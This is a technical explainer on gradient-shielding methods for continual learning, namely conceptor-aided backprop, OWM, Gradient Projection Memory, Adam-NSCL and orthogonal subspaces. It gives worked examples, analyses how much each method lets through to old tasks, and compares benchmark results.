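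Most laws of Boolean logic carry over to these operations, but the law that "C or C" equals C does not. Merging a conceptor with itself doubles $R$, so a singular value of $16/17$ becomes $32/33$. CAB therefore shields a direction more strongly each time another task uses it.

### Conceptor-aided backprop step by step

He and Jaeger first worked out the method for a linear model trained by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Suppose $W_{\text{old}}$ is a layer's weights from earlier tasks and $F = \neg A$, where $A$ is the conceptor of everything used so far. On a new task, the old weights leave an error $y - W_{\text{old}}x$. Ridge regression fits an increment $W_{\text{inc}}$ that predicts this error from $Fx$, the input after $F$ shrinks the components that earlier tasks used. The new weights are $W_{\text{old}} + W_{\text{inc}}$.

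When written as gradient descent, this differs from ordinary training in that the gradient contains $Fx$ in place of $x$, and the penalty applies to the increment $W - W_{\text{old}}$ instead of to $W$.

The translation is approximate. Training fits $W_{\text{inc}}$ to $Fx$, but the finished layer multiplies it by all of $x$, which adds a term $W_{\text{inc}}Ax$. He and Jaeger drop this term, arguing that the penalty drives it to zero. Dropping it would be exact for a hard projector, since the rows of $W_{\text{inc}}$ would then lie entirely in the free subspace. With conceptors, the used and free spaces overlap (a direction with $s = 0.5$ belongs half to each), so the term does not vanish completely.

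In a multilayer network, CAB keeps a used-space conceptor $A$ for the input of each weight matrix, starting with $A = 0$. It follows these steps for each task.

1. For each layer, compute $F = I - A$. On the first task $F$ is the identity matrix, so there is no shielding.
2. Run a batch forward in the ordinary way, with a constant 1 appended to each layer input so that the shield covers the biases too.
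3. Propagate the errors backwards in the ordinary way, through the full weight matrices. At each layer, compute the weight gradient as
$$\delta x^\top F + 2\lambda\,(W - W_{\text{old}}),$$
where $W_{\text{old}}$ holds the weights from the end of the previous task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the increment penalty.
4. Take an SGD step and repeat from step 2 until the task has converged. $F$ stays constant throughout.
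5. Run a batch of the task's examples through the trained network, record the layer inputs, and compute a conceptor $C$ for each layer.
6. Replace $A$ by $A \vee C$ and go on to the next task.

The shield acts only on the weight gradients, so lower layers receive the same error signals as in ordinary back-propagation. The increment penalty applies equally to every weight, unlike EWC's penalty, and $F$ does not shrink it.

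### What a soft shield lets through

Write $c = 1/a^2$. After one task, $F$ multiplies the gradient along a direction with mean square activity $q$ by

$$1 - s = \frac{c}{q + c} .$$

This factor is the leakage, the fraction of the gradient that remains in a direction earlier tasks use. He and Jaeger used an aperture of 4 in one experiment and 9 in another, which gives the following values.

| Mean square activity | Leakage at aperture 4 | Leakage at aperture 9 |
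|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.0625 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 86% | 55% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 93% |

A leakage of 86% sounds like no protection at all, but old inputs barely extend along such a direction, so changing the weights there has little effect on old outputs. One training step disturbs the output for an old input $z$ in proportion to $x^\top F z$. If old and new inputs are equally active along a direction, its contribution is typically about

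$$q \cdot \frac{c}{q+c} ,$$

which is always smaller than both $q$ and $c$. At aperture 4 this comes to 0.059 for a direction with activity 1 and 0.009 for one with activity 0.01. The strongly used direction, with its 6% leakage, still causes more interference per step than the weak one.

The shield slows movement along used directions but does not prevent it, which matters over many steps. The factors $c/(q+c)$ are all positive, so $F$ is invertible, and a shielded gradient $GF$ can be zero only if $G$ is zero. Without the increment penalty, shielded training can therefore settle only at points where ordinary training could also settle.

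For a single linear layer, it is possible to work out where this slow movement ends. Suppose small SGD steps with squared error continue until the layer fits the new task exactly. Of all the weight changes that achieve this, training with the soft shield then arrives at the one that minimizes

$$\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2 + a^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W z\rVert^2 ,$$

where the average runs over the old inputs $z$. This follows because the shielded steps measure distance with the matrix $F^{-1} = I + a^2R$. The layer accepts some change in its old outputs if this saves a large enough change in its weights, and the aperture sets the exchange rate.

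In the worked example from the previous section, the layer starts with weights $(2,0,0)$ and should output 2 for the old input $(1,0,0)$. The new task is to output 5 for one of three possible new inputs. The table gives the output for the old input after training has converged.

| New input | No shield | Conceptor, aperture 4 | Hard projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 3.50 | 2.17 | 2 |
| (1, 0.1, 0) | 4.97 | 4.56 | 2 |
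| (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 2 (new task not learned) |

With the first input, the layer has a free direction, and the conceptor protects the old output almost as well as a hard projector. With the second, the only free direction is so weak that the layer learns mostly through the leak. The hard projector preserves the old output here, but only by growing one weight to 30, whereas the conceptor leaves it at 4.4. With the third input, the conceptor only delays the loss of the old output. At a learning rate of 0.5, the error on the new input halves about every 23 steps, instead of every step without a shield. Stopping after 23 steps would leave the output at 3.5, which is wrong for both tasks.

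The number of training steps is therefore an implicit hyperparameter, so two experimenters who use the same aperture can measure different amounts of forgetting if one trains for longer.

The increment penalty gives the weights a resting place that does not depend on the stopping time. In the third case, let $u$ be the change in the first weight. The new task pulls on that weight with force $(3-u)$ times the leakage, while the penalty pulls back with $2\lambda u$. The two balance at

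$$u = 3\cdot\frac{\text{leakage}}{\text{leakage} + 2\lambda} .$$

In one experiment, He and Jaeger combined aperture 9 with $\lambda = 0.005$. The old output then settles at 3.65, compared with 4.97 under the penalty alone and 5 under the shield alone. The penalty is far too weak to hold the weight by itself, but it becomes effective here because the shield cuts the new task's gradient to 1.2% and leaves the penalty's gradient at full strength. In a free direction, where the leakage is 100%, the same penalty prevents only about 1% of the change that the new task requires.

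### CAB on handwritten digits

He and Jaeger tested CAB on the two MNIST benchmarks of the time. For permuted MNIST, they used a network of logistic units with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and ten outputs. They trained it with plain SGD on squared error, using a learning rate of 0.1 and an aperture of 4. After ten tasks in succession, average accuracy was 95.2%.

He and Jaeger also ran EWC on the same network and found that it did worse, though they warned that their settings might not show its best performance. The warning was justified, since papers from those years report at least three different scores for EWC on ten permuted tasks. A comparison by Zeng and colleagues lists about 89% for the run on He and Jaeger's network and about 97% for a network with two hidden layers of 800 units. Another group, whose result He and Jaeger quote, obtained about 93% with two hidden layers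 of 400 units. The choice of network and settings thus shifted EWC's score by eight points, more than the six points between CAB and EWC on the small network.

For disjoint MNIST, He and Jaeger used a network with one hidden layer of 800 units and repeated the experiment ten times.

| Method | Accuracy | Hidden layers | Unit type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAB | 94.91% (± 0.30) | 800 | logistic |
| Incremental moment matching | 94.12% (± 0.27) | 800 and 800 | rectified linear |
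| EWC | 52.72% (± 1.36) | 800 and 800 | rectified linear |

Incremental moment matching represents the plausible weights for each task with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, then looks for one set of weights that suits both tasks. He and Jaeger took the scores for this method and EWC from the paper that introduced incremental moment matching. CAB's lead of 0.8 points is larger than the spread between runs, and its network was smaller. But the networks also differed in unit type, and different people tuned them, so the comparison doesn't show that the shield caused the lead.

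EWC's 52.72% is no better than ordinary SGD without any protection, for which Zeng and colleagues list 53.85% on the network size that He and Jaeger used. Importance penalties like EWC's generally do badly when a network has to choose among classes from different tasks. CAB did well even though the two groups of digits occupy nearly the same directions, which makes the test harder for any shielding method.

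### Orthogonal weights modification

OWM starts from the hard projector. If the old inputs to a layer, the columns of $Z$, are linearly independent, the projector onto the free subspace is $I - Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top$. With thousands of similar images the inner matrix is singular or close to it, so its inverse does not exist or amplifies rounding errors. Zeng and colleagues add a small constant $\alpha$ to its diagonal:

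$$F = I - Z\,(Z^\top Z + \alpha I)^{-1} Z^\top .$$

They multiply the ordinary weight update by $F$ and treat $\alpha$ as a numerical safeguard, but $\alpha$ also turns the hard projector into a soft one.

The formula seems to require every old input, but a recursion avoids this. Start with $F = I$, and for each new vector $\bar x$ set

$$F \leftarrow F - \frac{F\bar x\,\bar x^\top F}{\alpha + \bar x^\top F \bar x} .$$

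Each update uses only the current $F$ and the new vector and requires no matrix inversion. The recursion comes from recursive least squares (RLS), a standard signal-processing method for fitting a linear model to data that arrive one item at a time. RLS maintains the matrix $(ZZ^\top + \alpha I)^{-1}$, and Zeng and colleagues use a matrix identity to show that this equals the OWM projector divided by $\alpha$.

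The connection explains more than the arithmetic. For a linear layer with error $\delta = Wx - y$ and initial weights of zero, RLS changes the weights by

$$-\,\frac{\delta\,x^\top F}{\alpha + x^\top F x}$$

after each example and then updates $F$. The result after any number of examples is exactly the ridge-regression solution for all of them together, whatever their order. In this special case, sequential learning and joint learning coincide and the problem of forgetting disappears. OWM gives up that exactness when it holds $F$ fixed during a task and takes many gradient steps, but it gains a method that works with several nonlinear layers and any loss.

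### The common form of the two shields

Because $(ZZ^\top + \alpha I)Z = Z(Z^\top Z + \alpha I)$, the matrix $Z(Z^\top Z + \alpha I)^{-1}$ equals $(ZZ^\top + \alpha I)^{-1}Z$. Substituting this into the OWM projector gives

$$F_{\text{OWM}} = I - (ZZ^\top + \alpha I)^{-1}ZZ^\top = \alpha\,(ZZ^\top + \alpha I)^{-1} .$$

For CAB, NOT of a conceptor is

$$F_{\text{CAB}} = I - R(R + cI)^{-1} = c\,(R + cI)^{-1}, \qquad c = a^{-2} .$$

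The CAB and OWM projectors both have the form $c(R + cI)^{-1}$, so the analysis of leakage applies to both. For $R$, CAB uses the average of $xx^\top$ over a task's inputs, while OWM uses the sum.

Suppose a task's inputs all have an activity of 1 along some direction, and both methods use a constant of $1/16$. OWM's leakage is 5.9% after the first input, 0.62% after ten, and 0.0006% after ten thousand. CAB's leakage is 5.9% regardless of the number of inputs, because the average does not change. It falls only when more tasks use the direction, because the OR operation adds the averages of different tasks. After ten tasks that use the direction equally, CAB's leakage is 0.62%.

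With $N$ input vectors from a single task, OWM with constant $\alpha$ is identical to a conceptor with aperture $\sqrt{N/\alpha}$. For 600 vectors and $\alpha = 1/16$, the aperture is 98, compared with the 4 and 9 that He and Jaeger used. OWM therefore behaves almost like a hard projector along the strongest directions, but updates can still leak along weak ones. A stricter shield leaves less room for new tasks.

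*Continual Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a revised version of the original OWM paper, adds a variant that exploits this softness by updating $F$ after every batch instead of at the end of the task. It performed equally well. With a hard projector, the first few batches would block directions that the task still needs. The variant avoids this by starting each task with a large $\alpha$ and gradually reducing it. Each batch enters the recursion with weight $1/\alpha$, so early batches shield their directions only weakly, while later ones shield them strongly. Updating after every batch also removes the need to keep a task's data for a second pass.

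### Batch means instead of inputs

In practice, OWM feeds one vector per batch into the recursion, computed from the batch's mean, rather than every input. The guarantee therefore covers only the span of these vectors.

A batch of two inputs, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, has the mean $(1,0)$. The recursion blocks updates along the first axis but not the second, so a later task can add any number $w$ to the second weight. The responses to the two inputs then change by $w$ and $-w$. Their average stays the same, but the difference between them, which a classifier might rely on, changes by $2w$.

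Random batches reduce this problem because their means vary around the overall mean and so reflect some of the variation within the task. If the inputs have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ along a given direction, the squared mean of a batch of $B$ inputs is on average $\mu^2 + v/B$, so the variance enters the recursion with only $1/B$ of its proper weight. The table shows the approximate leakage after one task with 60,000 images in batches of 100, with the constant set to $1/16$ throughout.

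| Activity along the direction | CAB | OWM with every input | OWM with batch means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, no variation | 5.9% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 5.9% | 0.0001% | 1.0% |
| Mean 0, variance 0.01 | 86% | 0.01% | 51% |

Using batch means therefore removes much of the strictness that comes from summing, in the directions that distinguish one image from another. A smaller $\alpha$ would partly compensate.

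A further problem arises in deeper layers. Zeng and colleagues describe passing the mean image of each batch through the network and recording the resulting activations, but these are not the mean activations, because the units are nonlinear. Suppose a hidden unit receives +1 for half of the images and −1 for the rest, and outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its mean output is 0.5, but the mean image gives it an input of 0 and so an output of 0. The recursion therefore treats the unit as inactive. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Feature Replay with Orthogonal Weight Modification for Continual Learning*, avoid this error by restating the recursion with the mean of the layer's own inputs.

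Shen and colleagues say that OWM would solve continual learning perfectly without the limits of its approximations, but that the network may still confuse classes from different tasks. To address this, they train a second network to imitate the activations just below the output layer, and replay these imitations while the output layer learns new classes. This only works if old images continue to produce the same activations, so they use OWM to keep the activations stable. On several image and text datasets, the combination performed substantially better than OWM alone.

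Other methods change the inputs used to build the projector. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defeating Catastrophic Forgetting via Enhanced Orthogonal Weights Modification*, define the recursion with a single mean vector per task, so ten tasks can block at most ten directions. They mainly criticize OWM and CAB for not using the information in the weights learned so far and for assuming that tasks have no classes in common. They therefore multiply the OWM projector by a second matrix, built from the old weights, whose form depends on whether the new task shares classes with earlier ones. In the update as they write it, this matrix is applied after the projector, so it can rotate a protected update back into directions that old inputs occupy, just as Adam can when applied after a projection.

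More recent variants replace batch means with cluster centres. *Orthogonal Weight Modification Enhances Learning Scalability and Convergence Efficiency without Gradient Backpropagation* (2026) keeps some of the inputs, groups similar ones into clusters, and protects the main directions of every cluster except the one currently being trained. This exception allows further improvement on an old task, which the original method prevented by blocking updates along that task's own directions. *Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a clustering version to agents that learn by trial and error and, like CAB, leaves the back-propagated errors unshielded.

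### A thousand classes on fixed features

OWM drew the most attention for its results on problems much larger than MNIST. Zeng and colleagues froze a pretrained deep image network and used it to turn each image into a feature vector. A classifier with a single weight matrix then learned the classes one at a time, seeing only examples of the current class. The table gives the final accuracy over all classes.

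| Dataset | Classes | Joint training | One class at a time, OWM | One class at a time, plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 78.31% | 75.24% | 4.27% |
| Handwritten Chinese characters | 3,755 | 97.46% | 93.46% | 35.86% |

The characters make up more than 99% of written Chinese by frequency of use, and people recognize them in handwriting with about 96% accuracy. The revised version of the paper reports a slightly lower accuracy for OWM, about 92%.

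Coming within four points of joint training is a strong result for a sequence of thousands of tasks, and several features of the set-up helped. The extractor never changed, so old images always produced the same inputs to the classifier, and errors could not build up from layer to layer. Each class was its own task, so the batch means were close to the class means, which summarize a class reasonably well when the features are good. With one linear layer and squared error, the experiment was also close to the special case in which recursive least squares reproduces joint training exactly.

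The initial weights also helped keep new classes from outscoring the correct ones on old images. Zeng and colleagues set all output weights to zero at the start, so the unit for a new class at first gives every old image a score of zero. The shield keeps that score near zero while the unit learns. The correct unit for an old image still scores higher, because it was trained towards the usual target of 1.

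However, most of the learning had taken place before the sequence began, because the feature extractors had been trained on the complete datasets, with all the classes at once. To see how much this mattered, Zeng and colleagues trained another extractor on only 500 of the characters. The classifier then learned the remaining 3,255 in sequence with an accuracy of nearly 80%, compared with 93% when the extractor had been trained on all the characters and the 0.03% expected from guessing.

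The gap is wider still without a pre-trained extractor. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, Zeng and colleagues used OWM to train an entire network from scratch, two classes at a time. Its final accuracy over all ten classes was 52.83%. The other methods they list did worse, with 31.09% for EWC, 32.36% for moment matching and 40.47% for a method called model adaptation. However, the OWM network still had a higher error rate on these ten classes than the classifier with frozen features had on a thousand.

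OWM also needed few examples. With the extractor trained on all the characters, it reached an accuracy well above 50% from one example per class and came close to its maximum with about ten. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to recursive least squares, which is known to converge faster than ordinary gradient descent.

### OWM against CAB

Zeng and colleagues say OWM shields gradients more effectively than CAB and gives "much better protection" to earlier knowledge. Their evidence on MNIST is mixed. Each row of the table compares networks of the same size.

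| Test | Hidden units | OWM | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten permuted tasks | 100 | 95.15% (± 0.08) | about 95.2% |
| Disjoint, two tasks | 800 | 96.30% (± 0.03) | 94.91% (± 0.30) |

The two methods perform equally well on permuted MNIST. On disjoint MNIST, OWM scores 1.4 points higher, a difference that Zeng and colleagues found statistically significant. They report a larger advantage for OWM on a harder version of the disjoint test, in which the network learns the ten digits one at a time. The order of the digits also affected the results on this version, and the network recognized 9 better if it had already learned 4 and 7.

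OWM's lead on disjoint MNIST fits the analysis of leakage. The two groups of digits share most of their directions, so a leak does more harm there than between scrambled images, and OWM leaks less along the strongest directions. But the networks differed in more than the shield. The OWM networks used rectified linear units, cross-entropy loss, momentum and early stopping, while the CAB networks used logistic units, squared error and plain SGD. The CAB scores in the table come from He and Jaeger's publication. A fair test would put both shields into the same network, train it the same way and vary the aperture. Since OWM without batch means is a conceptor with a large aperture, the test might show that He and Jaeger had simply set theirs too low.

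OWM's advantage over other methods on permuted MNIST grew with the number of tasks. After three tasks it scored 98.34%, about the same as moment matching (98.30%) and EWC (about 98.2%). After ten, on a network with two hidden layers of 800 units, it scored 97.52% to EWC's 97.0%. The differences were large only after a hundred tasks, when OWM scored about 85.4%, synaptic intelligence (another penalty on changes to important weights) 82.3%, and EWC 70.8%.

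## Full shielding of the main input directions

Conceptors and OWM weaken updates along the directions that earlier tasks use, but rarely fully block a direction. Other methods identify the most heavily used directions, remove them completely from the gradient and leave the rest of it unchanged. The best known is Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), from Saha and colleagues. *Learning in the Null Space*, published five years later, treats GPM as the pioneering work on gradient projection.

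### Gradient Projection Memory step by step

GPM trains on the first task without any shield. It then works as follows.

1. Draw a small random sample of the task's training examples (between 100 and 300 images in the published tests) and run it through the trained network.
2. For each layer, collect the layer inputs as the columns of a matrix $Z$. In a convolutional layer the columns are patches.
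3. Apply the SVD to $Z$, which gives singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ and their directions. Keep the smallest number $k$ of leading directions for which
$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2 \;\ge\; \tau \sum_i \sigma_i^2 ,$$
where the threshold $\tau$ is a number just below 1.
4. Store these directions as the columns of a matrix $M$, so that $MM^\top$ is the projector onto the protected subspace.
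5. During the next task, replace each gradient $G$ by $G - GMM^\top$.
6. After that task, collect a new sample $Z$ and subtract the part that the memory already covers, which leaves $\hat Z = Z - MM^\top Z$. Apply the SVD to $\hat Z$ and add the fewest new directions that bring the covered share of $Z$ up to $\tau$:
$$\lVert MM^\top Z\rVert_F^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat\sigma_i^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,\lVert Z\rVert_F^2 .$$
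Then return to step 5.

The subtraction in step 6 makes every new direction perpendicular to the stored ones. It also means a task adds no directions if the memory already covers enough of its inputs. On split CIFAR-100, the first convolutional layer gained seven directions from the first task, three from the second and none from the third. GPM never removes a stored direction.

### Choosing the threshold

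Suppose a layer has four inputs, and the squared singular values after the first task are 90, 6, 3 and 1. The first direction accounts for 90% of their total, the first two for 96% and the first three for 99%. A threshold of 0.95 therefore keeps two directions, and 0.99 keeps three.

Suppose the inputs of a second task also have a total squared length of 100, with 80 in the plane of the first two directions, 16 along the third and 4 along the fourth.

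| | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions stored after task 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of task 1's inputs left unprotected | 4% | 1% |
| Share of task 2's inputs available for learning | 20% | 4% |
| Directions stored after task 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Directions free for task 3 | 1 | 0 |

Weight changes along the discarded directions can still harm old tasks. A change of length 1 along a direction with squared singular value $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the total squared disturbance over the sample. The most that a change of this length can add is 90 without a shield, 3 with a threshold of 0.95, and 1 with a threshold of 0.99. But GPM does not limit how far the weights move along the discarded directions. At the 0.95 threshold, a change of length 10 along the third direction would add 300.

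The higher threshold slows down the second task. It leaves 4% of the squared length after the projection instead of 20%, so learning takes about five times as many steps at the same learning rate. After the second task, the layer with the higher threshold cannot learn anything more.

A direction's share of squared length is also an imperfect measure of how much a task needs it. For example, suppose a layer with two inputs has to tell $(10, 1)$ from $(10, -1)$. The squared singular values are 200 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so the first axis accounts for 99.01% of the total. A threshold of 0.99 therefore protects only the first axis, and later tasks can overwrite the weights along the second, which is the only axis that distinguishes the two classes. GPM does not subtract the mean of the inputs before applying the SVD, so a large component common to all of them can account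 for most of the threshold.

Saha and colleagues set the threshold separately for each benchmark, between 0.95 and 1. On permuted MNIST they used 0.95 for the first layer, which holds 87% of the small network's weights, and 0.99 for the others, to leave enough room for learning. On split CIFAR-100 they began at 0.97 and raised the threshold by 0.003 with each task. When they varied the threshold there, higher values disturbed old activations less and also improved average accuracy, so in that range the added protection helped accuracy more than the reduced room for learning hurt it.

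Kong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning*, suggest tightening the constraint over time because the final average accuracy depends more on keeping earlier tasks as their number grows. In their method, tightening alone made almost no difference on ten-task split CIFAR-100. It helped on 25 tasks from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of 200 kinds of object, where the mean change in accuracy on earlier tasks (BWT) improved from −7.69 to −5.07 percentage points.

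The sample size also limits how many directions GPM can store for each task. In a fully connected layer, 125 images give 125 input vectors, which can span at most 125 directions. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-100 network, GPM stored 98 directions after the first task and another 113 after the tenth. These counts are so close to the maximum that a larger sample would probably have yielded more directions. The protection still worked well in that experiment.

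*Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (2026) also uses this rule, with a threshold of 0.95, but applies the SVD to gradients accumulated from past tasks instead of to layer inputs.

### GPM on image benchmarks

Saha and colleagues tested GPM on four sequences of tasks, using plain SGD and averaging over five runs. One of them, Split miniImageNet, has twenty tasks with five kinds of object each, and its images have a higher resolution than those in CIFAR-100. The last sequence uses a different dataset for each of its five tasks: CIFAR-10, MNIST, house numbers from street photographs, letters in many typefaces, and clothing.

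| Benchmark | Output layer | GPM accuracy | BWT (points) | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | shared | 93.91% (± 0.16) | −3 | 96.70% |
| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | one per task | 72.48% (± 0.40) | 0 | 79.58% |
| Split miniImageNet, 20 tasks | one per task | 60.41% (± 0.61) | 0 | 69.46% |
| Five datasets | one per task | 91.22% (± 0.20) | −1 | 91.54% |

Except on MNIST, each task had its own output layer, and the network was told at test time which task it faced. The 72.48% on split CIFAR-100 is therefore the accuracy of choosing among the ten classes of a given task, not all hundred. All later tasks reused the first task's batch-normalization parameters, which removes a source of forgetting, but those parameters were not fitted to the later tasks' images.

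With a BWT of zero, the network's final accuracy equals its accuracy on each task just after learning it. The seven-point gap between GPM and joint training on split CIFAR-100 is therefore accuracy that the network never gained, rather than accuracy it lost. The shield may not account for the whole gap, because in joint training every task can benefit from the images of all the others, while in sequential training the first task has only its own.

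Saha and colleagues also ran a comparison without that advantage. They divided CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks of five related classes, such as five kinds of flower. Twenty separate networks, one for each task, averaged 61.00% accuracy, while a single network of the same size with GPM reached 57.72%.

GPM also did better than OWM in these tests, with 93.91% against 90.71% on permuted MNIST and 72.48% against 50.94% on split CIFAR-100. OWM's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 30 points on split CIFAR-100, which Saha and colleagues took as a sign that OWM does not scale well to convolutional networks. However, the comparison depends heavily on who set up the two methods. Wang and colleagues ran OWM on an 18-layer convolutional network with the same number of tasks and measured 68.89%, with a loss of only 1.88 points, though they remark that OWM's constant is hard to tune for each layer. On permuted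 MNIST, Zeng and colleagues had themselves obtained 95.15% with OWM on a smaller network, which is higher than GPM's score.

GPM also showed more forgetting when another group tested it. Kong and colleagues ran it on the same kind of 18-layer network and measured 73.66% accuracy on ten-task split CIFAR-100, with a BWT of −2.20 points. With the same photographs divided into twenty tasks, accuracy was 75.20% but BWT fell to −7.58. The algorithm does not guarantee the absence of forgetting seen in the original tests, which depended on the networks and thresholds used there.

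### Adam-NSCL

Wang and colleagues' method, Adam-NSCL, instead finds the directions that earlier tasks' inputs use least and confines updates to them. After each task, it applies the SVD to the running covariance of each layer's inputs and allows updates along every direction whose singular value is at most $a$ times the smallest.

The singular values of the covariance are proportional to the squared singular values of the inputs, so the earlier example applies here too. With values of 90, 6, 3 and 1, a cutoff of $a = 5$ frees the last two directions, as does a GPM threshold of 0.95. A cutoff of 10 frees the last three.

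The two rules respond differently to an almost unused direction, which can make the Adam-NSCL shield much stricter. Suppose the layer has a fifth input direction with a value of 0.01. GPM with a threshold of 0.95 still blocks two directions and leaves three free. In Adam-NSCL with $a = 10$, the limit drops from 10 to 0.1, and only the fifth direction is free. In the run on ten-task split CIFAR-100 with a cutoff of 10, the free directions held at most 1.3% of the total in the four layers that Wang and colleagues plotted, which corresponds to a GPM threshold of about 0.987 or higher.

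Adam-NSCL computes the covariance from each task's full training set, so it does not depend on a small sample. But it recomputes its free directions from scratch after each task. If the first of ten equally large tasks relied on a direction that no later task used, that direction's value in the average shrinks to a tenth by the end. It may eventually fall below the limit, and the direction would then be treated as free.

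As a remedy, Kong and colleagues tested combining the previous free subspace with the newly computed one after each task, using the SVD to extract the directions the two share. On twenty-task split CIFAR-100, this improved BWT from −7.67 to −3.66 points and raised accuracy slightly, from 75.53% to 76.31%. Picking directions at random from the two subspaces gave a BWT of −5.81, so mixing old and new estimates does not explain the whole gain.

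The next table compares the results that Wang and colleagues reported for Adam-NSCL with those that Kong and colleagues got when they ran GPM. Both groups used 18-layer networks with a separate output layer for each task.

| Benchmark | GPM accuracy | GPM BWT | Adam-NSCL accuracy | Adam-NSCL BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 73.66% | −2.20 | 73.77% | −1.60 |
| Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 75.20% | −7.58 | 75.95% | −3.66 |
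| Split TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | 58.96% | −6.96 | 58.28% | −6.05 |

The accuracies differ by less than one point in every row. Adam-NSCL forgets less, most clearly on the twenty-task sequence, but its cutoff matters more than the choice of method. On TinyImageNet, raising the cutoff from 10 to 20 lifted accuracy to 59.10%. Raising it further to 50 lowered accuracy to 57.14% and nearly doubled forgetting, to −11.57 points.

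Kong and colleagues give two theorems on this trade-off. The first bounds the new task's loss, and the bound tightens as the free subspace grows. The second bounds the damage to old tasks. They argue that this bound loosens as the free subspace grows because it contains the norm $\lVert UU^\top\rVert_2$ of the projector onto that subspace. Under the usual definition, however, this norm equals 1 for every projector, however many directions it keeps. Their experiment is better evidence for the trade-off: shrinking the free subspace steadily reduced forgetting, while accuracy first rose and then fell.

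Further evidence suggests that full blocking lowers accuracy on new tasks. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (Lin, Chu and Lai, 2021) averaged the weights of an Adam-NSCL network with those of a network trained without the projection. The averaged network reached 79.79% accuracy on ten-task split CIFAR-100, about six points more than Adam-NSCL alone.

### Subspaces assigned in advance

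GPM and Adam-NSCL identify the directions a task uses only after training on it. *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (Chaudhry, Khan and colleagues, 2020) divides the space among tasks before training begins. Its method, ORTHOG-SUBSPACE, works on the vector $h$ of $m$ features just below the output layer. It draws $m$ random perpendicular directions and splits them equally among the $T$ tasks. With 256 features and twenty tasks, each task gets 12 directions. If $P_t$ is the projector onto task $t$'s share, the output layer for that task receives only $P_t h$.

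Suppose there are two features, which task A reads along $(1,1)$ and task B reads along $(1,-1)$. While the network learns B, the features of an image from A change from $(3,1)$ to $(4,0)$. The change is a multiple of B's direction, so the sum of the features, which is all that A reads, is still 4. Old features can change here as long as they change only in directions that the old task does not use.

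The relation to GPM is easiest to see in the weight gradients. For an old example with error $\delta'$ and layer input $x'$, and a new one with error $\delta$ and input $x$, the inner product of the two gradients is

$$\langle \delta x^\top,\; \delta' x'^\top\rangle = (\delta^\top\delta')\,(x^\top x') .$$

A small step for the new task leaves the old loss unchanged if either factor is zero. GPM makes the second factor zero by removing old input directions from $x$. ORTHOG-SUBSPACE aims to make the first factor zero by giving the tasks perpendicular errors.

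This is harder to maintain through a deep network. Back-propagation multiplies the errors by one weight matrix after another, and an ordinary matrix does not preserve right angles. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore keep the columns of each weight matrix perpendicular and of length one throughout training, because multiplying by such a matrix preserves inner products. These matrices form a curved surface called the Stiefel manifold. After computing a gradient, the algorithm removes the part perpendicular to the surface and moves the weights along a path that stays on it.

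This protection is still approximate, even for small steps, because the derivation assumes that the units behave linearly. If the old image in the example has features $(3,0)$ because the second unit is switched off, a shift of $(1,-1)$ changes only the first unit. The features become $(4,0)$, and A's sum rises from 3 to 4. GPM's protection, by contrast, is exact for inputs inside its protected subspace.

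Chaudhry and colleagues used the first three tasks of each benchmark only for tuning. They then trained and evaluated on the remaining tasks, 20 for MNIST and 17 for the photographs, using each training example once. They measured forgetting as the drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy. The method stored no old examples for MNIST, but for the photographs it also replayed one stored example per class.

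| Benchmark | ORTHOG-SUBSPACE | Replay alone | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 86.6% | 79.5% | 91.3% |
| Rotated MNIST | 80.1% | 70.9% | 94.3% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 64.3% | 59.6% | 71.0% |
| Split miniImageNet | 51.4% | 49.8% | 65.1% |

The network needs the task's identity to choose the right projector, even on permuted MNIST, where GPM did not need it. The two methods' permuted-MNIST scores are therefore not comparable, and the number of tasks also differed.

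In the deeper networks used for photographs, the projectors do little by themselves. On split CIFAR-100, they gave 50.3% accuracy without replay or the constraint on the weights, compared with 42.6% for a network with no protection. Replay alone gave 59.6%, replay with projectors 61.2%, and the full method 64.3%. The full method also reduced the drop in accuracy on old tasks to 7 points, from 14 with replay alone. On split miniImageNet, adding the projectors to replay helped only when the weights were also constrained.

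Assigning directions to tasks in advance also requires an estimate of the number of tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest enlarging the feature layer if more tasks arrive than expected. Each task gets the same number of directions regardless of difficulty, while GPM gives a task as many as its inputs require.

### Privacy of the stored directions

Saha and colleagues present privacy as an advantage of GPM over replay, arguing that GPM meets the demands of data privacy because its memory contains no raw data. That is true of the memory, but the conclusion does not follow, because the memory contains directions computed from the data.

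In the first layer of a fully connected network, the inputs are the raw images, so the directions GPM stores there are the principal components of the sampled images, except that GPM does not subtract the mean. For a set of portraits, the first direction would look much like the average face, and the others like patterns of light and shade that distinguish one face from another. Together, the stored directions can reveal whose picture was in the sample, even though none of them need be a picture of a particular person.

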